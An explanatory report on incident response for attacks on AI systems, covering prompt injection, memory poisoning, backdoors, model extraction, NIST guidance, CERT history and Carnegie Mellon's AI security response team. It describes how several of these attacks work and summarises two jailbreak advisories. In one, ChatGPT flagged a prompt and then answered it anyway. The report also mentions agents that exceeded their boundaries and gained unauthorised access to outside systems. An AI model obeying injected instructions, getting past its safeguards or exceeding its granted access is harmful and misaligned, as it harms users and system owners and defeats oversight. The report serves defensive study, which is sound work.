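# Incident Response for Attacks on AI Systems and the Case for AI Security Incident Response Teams

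## What an attack on an AI system is, and what incident response involves

Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security incident. The practice began with ordinary computers and networks, and Carnegie Mellon University founded the first team for it, the CERT Coordination Center, in 1988. AI systems now need the same work. An attacker who wants to harm an AI system or turn it against its owner can tamper with the data it learns from, hide instructions in a web page it will read, or copy it by asking it enough questions. Responders then have to establish what happened, stop the attack, restore the system and warn others. Carnegie Mellon announced a team for AI security incidents in 2023, and in 2026 the US government set out plans to extend its general guidance on incident response to attacks on AI.

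### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, picture an AI system as two environments. In the training environment, developers fit a model to data. What comes out is a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In the operation environment, an application wraps those weights in other parts. For a chatbot or an AI agent (a system built on a language model that takes several steps and uses tools to reach a goal), these include:

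- the prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's request
- documents that the application fetches to inform an answer
- a memory that carries over from one session to the next
- tools, such as a browser or a connection to a company database
- the software and machines that host the rest

An attacker can target any of these. Security practitioners classify the harm by whether it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

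An evasion attack requires access only to the model's input. The attacker alters an image, a sound or a text so that the model misreads it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes security guidance, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its well-known cases include altered images that made vision models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into lanes of opposing traffic (NIST, 2025). The attack does not change the model, which will still label the next unaltered stop sign correctly.

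Prompt injection is an attack on language models that requires no mathematics. The attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and these make the model serve the attacker. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched document as one continuous text, and it cannot reliably distinguish an instruction from a passage it should only summarise. The attacker therefore needs no direct access to the system and can place the instructions in a web page, an email or a shared file. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites several weaknesses in shipped products that expose agents to attack, drawn from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). EchoLeak and ShareLeak concern the data that an agent handles, Reprompt concerns its context, and a weakness in GitHub Copilot concerns its tools.

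Memory and tools give attackers more to exploit in an agent than in a chatbot. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an entry that the agent will consult in later sessions, perhaps long after the malicious page it came from is gone. In tool misuse, the attacker gets the agent to send a file or run a command with permissions its owner gave it. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how attackers chain such steps to gain wider privileges and steal data.

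Data poisoning usually happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker inserts or changes some of the data that a model learns from, though tampering with the documents that an application retrieves also counts. If the attacker controls the weights directly, NIST calls this model poisoning. It is a risk mainly for models that many parties train jointly and for models from outside suppliers. At its crudest, poisoning makes a model perform badly. It can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A spam filter with a backdoor might work well except that it lets through any message containing one odd phrase. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to try that phrase.

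Model extraction copies a model's abilities by querying it many times. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs, and uses the pairs to work out how the model is built or to train a substitute that behaves the same way. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that a copy can be sold on a black market and can also help an attacker carry out evasion and other attacks. Extraction can look like heavy use by an ordinary customer, unlike the more familiar theft of breaking into a server and downloading the weights.

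Models also leak information about their training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker typically trains "shadow" models to imitate the target, using data sets whose contents are known, and then trains another model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs for records they were trained on from their outputs for records they have never seen. Given the target's output for the record in question, this last model predicts whether the target was trained on it. If the target was trained on histories of loan defaults, confirming that someone's record was included reveals something about that person's finances. Generative models sometimes also output training text that they have memorised word for word.

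Few organisations build all of these parts themselves. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as all the dependencies behind an AI system, including data sources, labelling, weights, retrieval collections, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. An attacker who compromises a supplier reaches every customer who receives the compromised component. Even a downloaded weights file can contain malicious code.

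Thapa and colleagues illustrate how far damage can spread with a hypothetical electricity transmission operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with an upstream source of documents, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired employee with little time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment. Prompt injection, data poisoning and supply-chain compromise each describe part of this event.

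Attacks on the hosting layer often target availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* describes inputs that consume as much computation, retrieval or paid tool use as possible, so that the owner faces an outage or a very large bill. Attackers with access to the physical memory that holds a model can leak its weights or make it malfunction.

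It is harder to establish how often attacks on AI systems happen than how they work. Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in operation. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers, which cost less and work more reliably than an attack tuned to a particular model. The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, and they report a growing number of AI-specific attacks since. Responders should probably expect combined attacks, in which the attacker uses a stolen password to get in and then targets the model.

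Organisations will still need incident response as defences improve. Much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but NIST points out that widely used learning algorithms have no equivalent. Defenders adopt many protections because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack can defeat them.

### The incident response life cycle

Computers constantly produce events such as logins, software updates and transactions, but only some of these are incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a 2014 US statute, which defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers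 violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

*Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) divides incident response into a cycle of four phases.

During preparation, before any incident occurs, the organisation sets up and trains a team, collects contact details, and gives people ways to report suspected incidents, including anonymously. It records normal activity on its systems, stores cryptographic hashes of critical files (short fingerprints that change if the file does), and keeps clean copies of its software to reinstall. Many teams also pack a "jump kit", a case containing a laptop, analysis software and storage media, and nobody may borrow from it.

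In detection and analysis, the team decides whether an incident has happened and how bad it is. For many organisations this is the hardest part. Attacks rarely have a detectable precursor, which is a sign that an incident may happen later. Indicators, which are signs that an incident may have happened already, are very common. Intrusion sensors can raise thousands or even millions of alerts a day, and some of them are false. Cichonski and colleagues advise ranking incidents by the damage to services, the damage to information, and the effort that recovery would take, rather than handling them in order of arrival. Some incidents allow no recovery. For example, once a thief has published stolen records, the sensible course is to warn the people concerned and prevent the next theft.

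Containment, eradication and recovery form the third phase. Containment stops the attack from doing further harm and gives responders time to plan a repair. It may mean shutting a system down, disconnecting it or disabling one function, and the choice depends on the likely damage, the need to preserve evidence and how badly people need the service. Disconnecting a system can itself cause damage, because a malicious program may check regularly that it can reach another machine and destroy the data on the disk when the check fails. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, such as malware and hijacked accounts, and closes the vulnerabilities that let the attacker in. Recovery returns the system to normal operation. Administrators restore clean backups, rebuild machines from scratch, install patches and change passwords, and they often watch the system more closely afterwards because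 attackers may return.

In the last phase, review, the team reports on the cause and cost of the incident and on what would prevent another, and uses the lessons in preparation. In practice the phases overlap. A team removing malware from one machine often finds it on another and goes back to analysis.

### From a handbook for teams to a profile of a framework

The 2012 guide was the second revision of NIST Special Publication 800-61, which had replaced a document from 1991. The first edition, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Grance, Kent and Kim, 2004), covered how to establish a response capability, choose staff and keep up their skills, and handle five common categories of incident. The first revision, published under the same title (Scarfone, Grance and Masone, 2008), had the same purpose. Both were practical manuals for organisations building a new response capability.

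When Nelson and colleagues published the third revision in April 2025, they judged that circumstances had changed since 2012. Incidents were then relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and organizations cannot wait until the end to draw lessons. Nelson and colleagues also concluded that technical detail changes too quickly for any single static publication. They therefore rewrote the guide as a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general scheme for managing cyber risk, which dates from 2014.

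The framework's current version has six Functions: Govern (setting strategy and policy), Identify (establishing what the risks are), Protect (putting safeguards in place), Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (acting on them), and Recover (restoring what they damaged). Improvement, a category within Identify, covers lessons drawn from all six at any time. The old phases map to these Functions as follows.

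| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

The revision also spreads the work across the organisation. Leaders may have to approve the shutdown of a critical service, lawyers read the contracts with suppliers, and outside providers take on tasks that a contract should spell out. This suits AI well enough, since a company that rents its model from a provider cannot investigate alone. The 2025 text gives up practical detail in exchange, so a responder dealing with a poisoned model can use it to organise the response but must look elsewhere for how to carry it out.

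### AI under attack and AI-induced incidents

NIST has begun to consider what the guidance should add for AI. The federal AI Action Plan told it to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams, and in May 2026 it held a workshop on incidents in which AI systems are, in NIST's words, "both targets and sources of risk". At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed splitting the field in two in *AI Incident Management*.

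Raunak and Cihon's first category, AI under attack, covers AI cybersecurity incidents. The working definition comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) playbook, which describes how the US government and its industry partners share information about such incidents. An AI cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system it enables or creates, or information stored on any of these systems. Their examples include prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning, inference of training data, and compromise of suppliers or hosting infrastructure.

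The other category, AI-induced incidents, covers harm from the misuse or malfunction of an AI system whose security has not been compromised. Examples include help with a bioweapon, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and failures in critical infrastructure. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a similar division between security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system.

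An attack on an AI system can at first look like an ordinary error. Suppose a company's chatbot starts to recommend a fraudulent website because someone has slipped false pages into the documents it consults. This is data poisoning, and it counts as an AI cybersecurity incident because the system has lost its integrity. But the first person to complain will report only a wrong answer, which could also be a hallucination. The responder can't tell which category applies until they find the false pages.

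In the next case, a user asks a model for help with a crime and gets it. Nobody has altered the model or anything around it, so the incident is AI-induced. The general 2014 definition might also have covered this case, because it includes violations of acceptable-use policies, but the working definition for AI has no such clause. If the user first had to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking), Kiribuchi and colleagues would count that as a failure of integrity, which moves the case towards the other category.

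Copying a model raises the same difficulty. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack, but they classify distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one's outputs, as misuse when a hostile actor uses it to train an uncensored version of a model. The queries in the two cases could look alike. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish extraction from legitimate distillation by intent and permission, but a query log does not record intent.

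The last case is an agent that reads a hostile web page while comparing hotel prices and then emails its owner's documents to a stranger. Prompt injection makes this an AI cybersecurity incident, even though the weights, code and servers are unchanged and the agent used only permissions it already had. If the agent had sent the same documents without any hostile page, the incident would be a malfunction. Pustozerova and colleagues point to real examples of such malfunctions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents recently exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Such an event is AI-induced from the developer's point of view, but an ordinary intrusion for the owner of the system that the agent entered.

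The proposed distinction is therefore based on an incident's cause, but responders see its symptoms first. This makes the distinction more useful for deciding who should write which guidance than for sorting reports in the first hours. NIST intends to use it for guidance, with one workstream updating cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and another making recommendations on misuse and malfunction. The scope of the first workstream is still undecided. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, observed that AI may be the victim in an incident or may act for someone by deceiving people or amplifying an attack, and that only the victim role fits the working definition. He also asked which example incidents would justify new guidance at all.

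### Where ordinary response comes under strain

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, partly answers Nelson's question. According to the agenda, data leaks already fit established response practice, but attacks on a model's integrity, model theft and manipulated inputs fall largely outside it, without clear ways to detect them, establish who or what was behind them, or repair the damage. This is expert judgement, and some of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a security company that discloses a commercial interest in several of the recommendations. Other work is consistent with this view, however. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, some incidents require an organisation to quarantine an agent's memories,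 and others to retrain a model or withdraw its files. According to *AIR (2026)*, a paper on incident response for agents, conventional response is hard to transfer directly to agents because it already struggles with incomplete visibility, late or noisy alerts and several repairs at once.

Ordinary incident response assumes that responders can reproduce the fault, that the attacker had to break in visibly, that a patch will fix the vulnerability, and that a clean backup exists. These assumptions are less reliable when the target is an AI system.

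## How computer emergency response teams work

The main institutions of incident response trace back to one attack on ordinary computers in November 1988.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student at Cornell University released a program onto the early internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Morris worm, named after its author, copied itself from machine to machine without needing other software to carry it. It exploited two configuration errors in Unix and a buffer overflow (a bug that lets oversized input overwrite a program's memory), and guessed passwords. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online, according to *The Morris Worm*, an account written for the attack's 30th anniversary.

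Nobody was in charge of defending the network. *Computer Security*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that two computer scientists at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, led the response for 72 hours. Programmers at MIT, Berkeley and Utah took the worm's code apart, and each group worked out part of what it did. Scherlis and Squires helped them check their fixes, passed the fixes on and answered questions from everyone else. The worm was clogging the network they needed for this work, and a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

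The programmers had the skill to beat the worm, but they had no place to pool their findings and no sender whom every site would recognise. A history of the period quoted by Internet Health Report calls the reaction "isolated and uncoordinated". Scherlis blames the network's growth. Early users often left their machines open because they mostly knew and trusted one another, but the network had become too large for that.

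Scherlis and Squires wrote to the head of DARPA to propose a "National Computer Infection Action Team", which would have staff on duty around the clock for emergencies and a standing role in prevention. According to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, on 14 November, and the two agreed to start the team there. DARPA announced it on 6 December as the Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its job was to respond to threats, coordinate research, and find and repair vulnerabilities. Scherlis also wanted institutions to have a safe place to share information they would not make public.

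### From one centre to a worldwide forum

The founders expected other teams to follow, and several did within two years. Each had its own funding, reporting rules and constituency (the people it served). The teams struggled to work together across languages, time zones and technical conventions. According to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), another worm, known as WANK, exposed the problem in October 1989, and the teams formed the forum in 1990 to deal with it.

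FIRST gives its members ways to find one another, common tools for alerts, and shared working practices, but it has no authority over them. Houle counted 188 members in 41 countries in *FIRST* (2007). By January 2026 there were more than 820 teams in more than 110 countries, including national teams and groups inside Google, Airbus and Samsung, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

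National teams handle incidents that matter to a whole country and act as its contact for teams abroad. France's team, now called CERT-FR, has belonged to FIRST since 2000. In 2003, the US Department of Homeland Security modelled its own team, US-CERT, on CERT/CC. CERT/CC then moved towards research, training and handling newly found vulnerabilities. Richard Pethia, its longtime director, told Communications of the ACM that federal agencies did much of the front-line work and that CERT/CC helped if called.

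Scherlis considers the spread of teams a success, despite the apparent waste of two US teams having overlapping missions. He said of a single team for everyone that "nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

### Four kinds of body

People use "CERT" loosely for almost any of these teams, although Carnegie Mellon has registered it as a trademark. The generic term is computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Three other kinds of group work alongside an organisation's own CSIRT. A product security incident response team (PSIRT) handles flaws in its company's products. A coordinating centre, such as CERT/CC, brings together parties that have no other reason to deal with each other. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets members of one sector exchange threat information.

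| | Organisation's own CSIRT | Vendor's PSIRT | Coordinating centre | ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The organisation's staff and systems | Users of the company's products | Vendors, researchers and the public | Member organisations in one sector |
| Authority | Whatever management grants, sometimes including the power to disconnect systems | Can press its own engineers for a fix, but cannot make customers install it | Usually none over vendors; relies on persuasion and on its freedom to publish | None over members, who share by agreement |
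| What comes in | Alerts, reports from staff, outside warnings | Reports of weaknesses from researchers, customers and coordinators | Reports of weaknesses, especially those that affect several vendors; requests for help | Members' accounts of attacks, government warnings |
| What it does | Investigates, contains the attack, restores systems | Reproduces the weakness, ranks it, manages the fix | Finds the affected vendors and agrees the timing with them | Compares reports and looks for patterns |
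| What goes out | Instructions to staff, reports to management and regulators | Patches and security advisories | Private notices to vendors, then public advisories | Alerts and signs of attack for members to look for |

Suppose a bank finds an intruder who got in through an unknown weakness in its remote-access software. The bank's CSIRT disconnects the server, traces what the intruder touched and rebuilds the machine. It reports the weakness to the software company's PSIRT, because only that company can change the product. The PSIRT discovers that the faulty code comes from a library that a dozen other companies also use, and it asks a coordinating centre to contact them. Meanwhile, the bank tells its ISAC which network addresses the intruder used, so that other banks can search their records for them.

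These types overlap in practice. A national CSIRT often coordinates disclosure too, and a large software company has both a CSIRT for its own network and a PSIRT for its products. Vendors also work together. Some set up a consortium, ICASI, in 2008 to work on problems that affected several companies, and it joined FIRST's group for PSIRTs in 2021, according to FIRST's *Press Releases*. The US government now plans an ISAC for AI.

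### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately so that those affected can fix it before it becomes public. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which describes a protocol CERT/CC proposed for this process, reduces it to two questions that everyone who learns of a vulnerability asks: what to do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when. The case closes when no further action is needed and nobody else needs to be told.

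1. **Report.** The finder tells the vendor, or goes to a coordinating centre if the vendor is hard to reach or does not answer. CERT/CC has a public reporting page, which Carnegie Mellon's AI security incident response team (AISIRT) also uses.
2. **Validation.** Whoever receives the report tries to reproduce the weakness and judges how serious it is. Some reports fail here.
3. **Finding the affected vendors.** So much software now contains shared libraries that many of CERT/CC's cases involve several vendors. Each of them needs private notice.
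4. **Fix.** The parties agree on an embargo, a period of secrecy in which vendors write and test a patch. Participants can decline an embargo or leave it, so it holds only while they cooperate.
5. **CVE number.** An authorised organisation assigns the weakness an identifier in the public CVE catalogue. This can happen earlier in the process.
6. **Publication.** The vendor releases the patch with an advisory, and the catalogue entry goes public. Customers still have to install the patch.

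Events do not always follow this order. Householder's model tracks whether six events have happened in each case: the vendor learns of the problem, a fix is ready, users install it, the public learns of the problem, a working method of attack becomes public, and someone observes attacks. The first three can happen only in that order, but the other three can happen at any time, even before the vendor learns of the problem, and an embargo then loses most of its purpose.

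A case from July 2026 shows the records that the later steps produce. WordPress, a program that runs websites, was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that a site passes to its database as a command. SANS, a security training organisation, published an entry for this vulnerability, CVE-2026-60137, that links to the developers' advisory and to version 7.0.2 of WordPress. The entry also links to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, to which CISA added this one on 21 July. Finding the affected vendor was simple because the developers maintain the core program themselves, but reaching the owners of all the websites that run it is much harder.

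The vulnerability scored 5.9 out of 10 for severity, so a site owner who prioritized repairs by score alone could have delayed fixing it. Its listing as exploited was a better guide to its urgency than the score.

Governments want more organisations to be able to receive vulnerability reports. In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands published guidance on setting up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

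### What makes these bodies work

Most computer emergency response teams cannot give orders to outsiders, so they depend on outsiders being willing to contact them and act on the information they send.

Computer emergency response teams need known contact points, because searching for the right person during an attack takes hours that they may not have. FIRST requires its members to publish their contact details, according to BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response*, and Pethia said that CERT/CC had built fast, secure channels to about 800 software developers.

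Sharing reports also requires trust, because a report of an attack exposes the victim's weaknesses, and an early report of a vulnerability would help any attacker who saw it. FIRST therefore vets applicants. A new team needs two sponsors from the existing membership and receives a site visit (FIRST, 2017). Internet Health Report describes how connections between teams helped Raaum, a former chairwoman of FIRST, deal with a major hack at a university.

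Shared identifiers let developers, CISA and a site's owner be sure that they are discussing the same vulnerability. SANS linked WordPress version 7.0.2 to a second vulnerability, CVE-2026-63030, so a responder who hears only of "the WordPress bug" can't tell which one a colleague means. A scanner that compares a company's software with a list also needs the identifier to distinguish the two vulnerabilities.

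Practice matters because few people can learn this work during a crisis. CERT/CC runs dozens of training courses, and its staff have shown victims on site how to collect data without spoiling it as evidence. In Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), Chris Gibson, FIRST's chief executive, says he expects teams that already share intelligence and coordinate to cope best with the 2026 surge of vulnerabilities. Gibson has an obvious interest in saying so, and most of the evidence for all four conditions is testimony from people who run such teams. The WANK worm does support the conditions, though, because several teams existed by then and still coordinated badly.

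### The strain of volume

FIRST counted 49,972 new entries in the CVE catalogue in 2025 (Computer Weekly, 2026). The catalogue had gained more than 67,000 in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, nearly double the 2025 figure.

O'Flaherty and Help Net Security both attribute much of the rise to AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gives a narrower explanation for January to April, when publications ran 46% above FIRST's February forecast. It traces almost all of the excess to two organisations that had sharply increased their output, not to a sudden decline in software security. The explanations are compatible, since AI tools may have allowed such an increase, but Gamblin's data end in April and cannot account for the months since.

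Each CVE entry creates further work. NIST, for example, adds details to the entries in its National Vulnerability Database to help organisations use them. Submissions to the database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). NIST has since cut back sharply on adding those details, according to *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* (2026) by Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools.

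Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new entries do not identify the affected software in a machine-readable form. Organisations therefore cannot automatically match these entries to their own systems. Responders who deal with AI products have the same difficulty, because weaknesses such as EchoLeak go into the same catalogue.

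CISA published a plan in September 2026 to improve the quality of entries through better governance, wider participation, better data infrastructure and more reliable content. The experts Starks interviewed supported the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck called it more a basis for a future framework than a framework, and said CISA could already publish many of the plan's proposed measures of success. The government has also started Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider Gold Eagle's promises overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

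### Money, staff and legal protection

MITRE, a non-profit, runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 it disclosed that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place, and warned that a break in service would damage national databases, security tools and incident response operations, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the $57.8 million contract for 11 months at the last minute, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

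CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the CVE contract so that it no longer faces the same expiry, and the programme appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget, according to sources cited in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026).

People still disagree about who should run the CVE programme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the US government has always been the only funder of a service used worldwide, and proposes that other countries share the cost and the governance. During the 2025 crisis, members of the programme's community set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that could run it independently. CISA replies that private bodies would face conflicts of interest and that it is accountable to the public. This is a stronger argument against privatisation than against sharing costs among governments,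 which would also make the programme less dependent on one agency's budget. DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that Congress has considered writing CISA's role into law, but that officials warned rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

CISA's loss of staff makes that dependence riskier. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, have left since the start of 2025. The agency plans to hire 300 people, but the proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more positions. About 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance in September, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

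An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with. State and local officials have also complained of slower support. Nobody has measured the effect yet, but members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body, to do so. Some experts told Axios they had doubted CISA's effectiveness at protecting critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

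US law protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats, but that protection depends on a stopgap measure that ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If it lapses, company lawyers may tell security staff to share less, which would leave ISACs with fewer reported attacks to warn their members about.

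## The first AI security incident response team

In the summer of 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, decided that AI needed its own response team. Their data showed a continuous increase in attacks that used AI and in attacks on AI systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team, AISIRT, began operating partially in August 2023 and fully in October, and the institute announced it in November.

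Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, gave AISIRT the jobs of responding to threats and incidents arising from advances in AI and leading research on how to analyse such incidents and reduce vulnerabilities. The team would also support response capabilities that a US executive order on AI had called for. Paul Nielsen, the institute's director, said there was a need for "a coordination center in the AI ecosystem", and the team's public work since then has been closer to coordination than to incident response.

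### Structure, staff and constituency

The founders based AISIRT on an ordinary CSIRT and kept the existing rules of engagement for cyber incidents. They gave it four components:

- an incident response element, which deals with attacks
- a toolset for discovering vulnerabilities in AI systems, ideally before attackers do
- a framework for managing vulnerabilities, from the first report to the fix
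- a situational awareness service, which follows new threats so that the team can warn people about them

Only the first of these is mainly about attacks already under way.

The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. The other members are system and database administrators, network engineers, machine learning practitioners and threat intelligence researchers, and the team brings in specialists from the university, other academic institutions and industry as needed. An AI incident can require most of these skills at once. If someone has added false pages to the documents a chatbot retrieves, a database administrator can identify the account responsible, a network engineer can trace the connection's source, and a machine learning practitioner can test whether removing the pages corrects the chatbot's answers.

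AISIRT concentrates on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use, but its announced scope is much wider, from "commerce and lifestyle platforms" to critical infrastructure. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Greg Touhill, director of the institute's CERT Division, said the team took reports from government, industry and consumers. He named the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security as sponsors, and said CERT/CC shared information with more than 3,900 companies.

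The team also takes a broad view of vulnerabilities. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute, included traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses in machine learning itself, and flaws that allow a joint attack on both. The Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024) uses the same three categories for attacks. An intruder who steals an administrator's password to poison a model's training data would be carrying out a joint attack.

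### What the leaders learned in the first six months

McIlvenny and Touhill presented eight lessons at the 2024 RSA Conference, a security industry event. The most important was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. Touhill had already explained to Federal News Network that models run on software, and that what people reported to CERT/CC about AI mirrored what it had seen over more than 30 years. The reports covered tampering with supply-chain data, attacks on algorithms, defects in hardware and software, and scans by people trying to work out how a model was built. If he is right, responders can adapt their existing processes, which McIlvenny and Touhill called mature, instead of inventing new ones.

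Some of the reported problems were ordinary mistakes. Touhill called them "self-inflicted wounds" by developers who had neglected good software engineering in their rush to release products, so he and McIlvenny recommended simulated attacks throughout development and security training designed for AI developers. They also found vulnerabilities in every part of an AI system, not just in the model. For example, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors can leak sensitive information from memory.

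They also learned that complexity makes triage, diagnosis and troubleshooting harder. An AI system may run across several vendors' clouds, take in far more data than a normal business system, and combine several programming languages. Touhill said that this makes it extremely difficult to distinguish an attack from a defect. The abstract of the RSA Conference talk, *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, adds data poisoning as a third possibility that responders have to distinguish.

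Touhill also argued that when a model keeps learning and its data keep changing, investigators can never quite replicate the moment something went wrong. This is too strong as a general rule, because many models keep the same weights after release, and a team that has saved the weights, the prompt and the fetched documents can often come close to reproducing the original behaviour. The claim does fit a hosted service whose vendor changes it without notice.

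The leaders' last major complaint was that tools to identify AI vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". AI tools have since become good at finding weaknesses in ordinary code. This helps with the software around a model, but a code scanner will not find a backdoor in the model's weights.

All of this comes from the people who run the team, after about half a year of operation. The published account of the talk contains no case data. McIlvenny expected that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

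### Two cases, from report to publication

There appears to be no public count of AISIRT's cases. Soon after the launch, Touhill said that all the AI vulnerabilities people had reported were under embargo. The best public evidence of how such cases proceed is in CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, its advisories on individual weaknesses. The notes carry CERT/CC's name, not AISIRT's, but both teams take reports through the same web page.

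CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that researcher Dave Kuszmar reported. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and tested the jailbreak itself. ChatGPT removed the prompt, displayed a message that the prompt violated usage policies, and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC got the same result several times in a row, so at least this kind of weakness can be reproduced. It published the note on 30 January 2025, 45 days after notifying OpenAI, and reported that the company had mitigated the vulnerability. The note includes a general statement from an OpenAI spokesperson but no account of what the company changed. Users had no update to install and no version number to check.

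The second case involved many vendors. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven affected by the second. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X on 8 April, 17 days before publication on 25 April. Both lists include Microsoft's Copilot, but the note gives no notification date for Microsoft.

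Of the seven entries in the note's vendor section, only DeepSeek's includes a statement. DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the "internal parameters" in the reporter's example were hallucinations and that nothing had leaked. It considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, but promised to keep improving its protections. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It did not name them, so the note doesn't show which of the eight services were safe by the end of April.

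CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought the risk was higher because they affected so many services at once. Neither note includes a CVE number.

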